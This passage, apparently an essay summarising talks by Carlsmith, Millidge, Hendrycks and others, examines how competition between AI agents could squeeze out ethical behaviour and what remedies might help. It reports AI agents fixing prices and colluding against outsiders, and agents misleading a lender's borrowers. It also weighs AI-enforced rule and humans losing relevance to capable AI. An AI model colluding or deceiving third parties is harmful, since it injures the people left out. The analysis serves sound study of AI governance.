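Cooperation between agents can also leave other people out. Alder's agent may deal with the same brokers every week for years, but a borrower with a five-year loan may never come back. Two lenders' agents that learn to trust each other might fix interest rates, as several vending agents fixed the price of drinks. Hendrycks fears that people could be left out on a larger scale. People have little to trade with ravens and rarely cooperate with them, and very capable AI systems may come to have as little to gain from people.

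A reply in the discussion of Millidge's talk concedes that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that the cooperation it produces needn't include humans. For obedient agents, this matters mainly where their principals don't need the people they harm. Millidge's argument is most encouraging for restrained principals when they deal repeatedly with rivals of similar strength who can see what they do.

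### Remedies and their dangers

In Christiano's example, people start with 99% of the resources. If each group can copy what the AI does, they can keep nearly all of them. But if an ethical constraint slows their annual growth by 2 percentage points, their share falls to half in about 230 years. If it slows growth by 20 points, that takes about 23 years. A lead therefore mostly delays this decline, unless the leaders use it to change the rules or shut down dangerous rivals. But a majority strong enough to shut down a dangerous AI would also decide which rivals were dangerous, and could shut down a harmless competitor.

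Millidge suggests a looser version, in which people align as many AI systems as they can to somewhat different but overlapping values. The well-behaved majority could then unite against anyone who builds a destructive AI. This relies less on any single leader, but a coalition formed to stop destructive AI may not care whether Birch misleads its borrowers.

**Binding agreements** are useful when a contest would leave everyone worse off, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make promises easier to enforce. Suppose two powers would each end up with 40% of some resource after a race that wasted the other 20%. If they split it equally without a race, each gets 50%. Even a rival that cares only about how much it ends up with could sign such a deal, as long as it expected the other side to keep it. A rival that wants to consume as much as possible now wouldn't sign. Reliable promises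 also help cartels, and officials who want to bind one another to a coup.

A restrained principal doesn't need to keep up if it can easily defend what it has. If restrained lenders grow 3% a year and their rivals grow 5%, the restrained lenders' share of the market falls from 90% to about 55% in a century, but they also become about twenty times as rich. In space, long distances might favour whoever arrives first, and one participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%. Others doubted this, because the most efficient structures might be easy targets.

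Secure property rights would protect Alder but not Birch's customers. They would also protect every owner, including one who uses his property to torture others. And since they wouldn't stop unrestrained principals from growing faster, the share of AI that acts ethically could still fall towards zero.

**Agents with several moral views.** Hendrycks suggests building restraint into agents, alongside inspections and institutions that encourage cooperation. For example, an agent might simulate a parliament in which 40% of the delegates want to maximize happiness, 30% insist on moral duties and 30% care most about good character. The delegates would bargain and vote, so no single theory could lead the agent to extremes. He warns that values fixed today could preserve our mistakes, just as an AI built in the 1960s might have preserved that period's prejudices. Birch would also prefer an agent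 without a parliament, so developers would have to install one in every agent on the market.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition itself, at least against agents that value only growth. These could include a ban on creating such agents, or caps on military power, reproduction, new technology or expansion into space. Unlike a lead or secure property, such limits can stop a rival from profiting from conduct that others refuse to copy.

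They also require someone powerful enough to enforce them everywhere. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. People who argue for strict control tend to imagine the version they favour, but may get an incompetent or totalitarian one. Control may not end competition, because factions inside the controlling body will compete with one another.

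Suppose unlimited competition would eventually leave 30% of AI acting ethically, while a single ruler would make all of it ethical or none of it. The expected share of ethical AI is higher under a ruler if the chance of getting a good one is above 30%. But the chance of ending up with no ethical AI could still be almost 70%, and people may never be able to remove a bad ruler, because if AI agents enforce his orders and always obey, there are no soldiers or officials left to refuse.

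Narrower limits take less power to enforce. Carlsmith accepts that if only a few kinds of values have an unfair advantage, it may be enough to restrict those and leave everyone else alone. Similarly, a regulator could forbid lenders to mislead borrowers but let them compete on price, speed and service. Birch's agents would keep looking for tricks that the ban doesn't cover, so the regulator would need capable agents of its own. Those agents would obey the regulator as faithfully as Birch's obey Birch.
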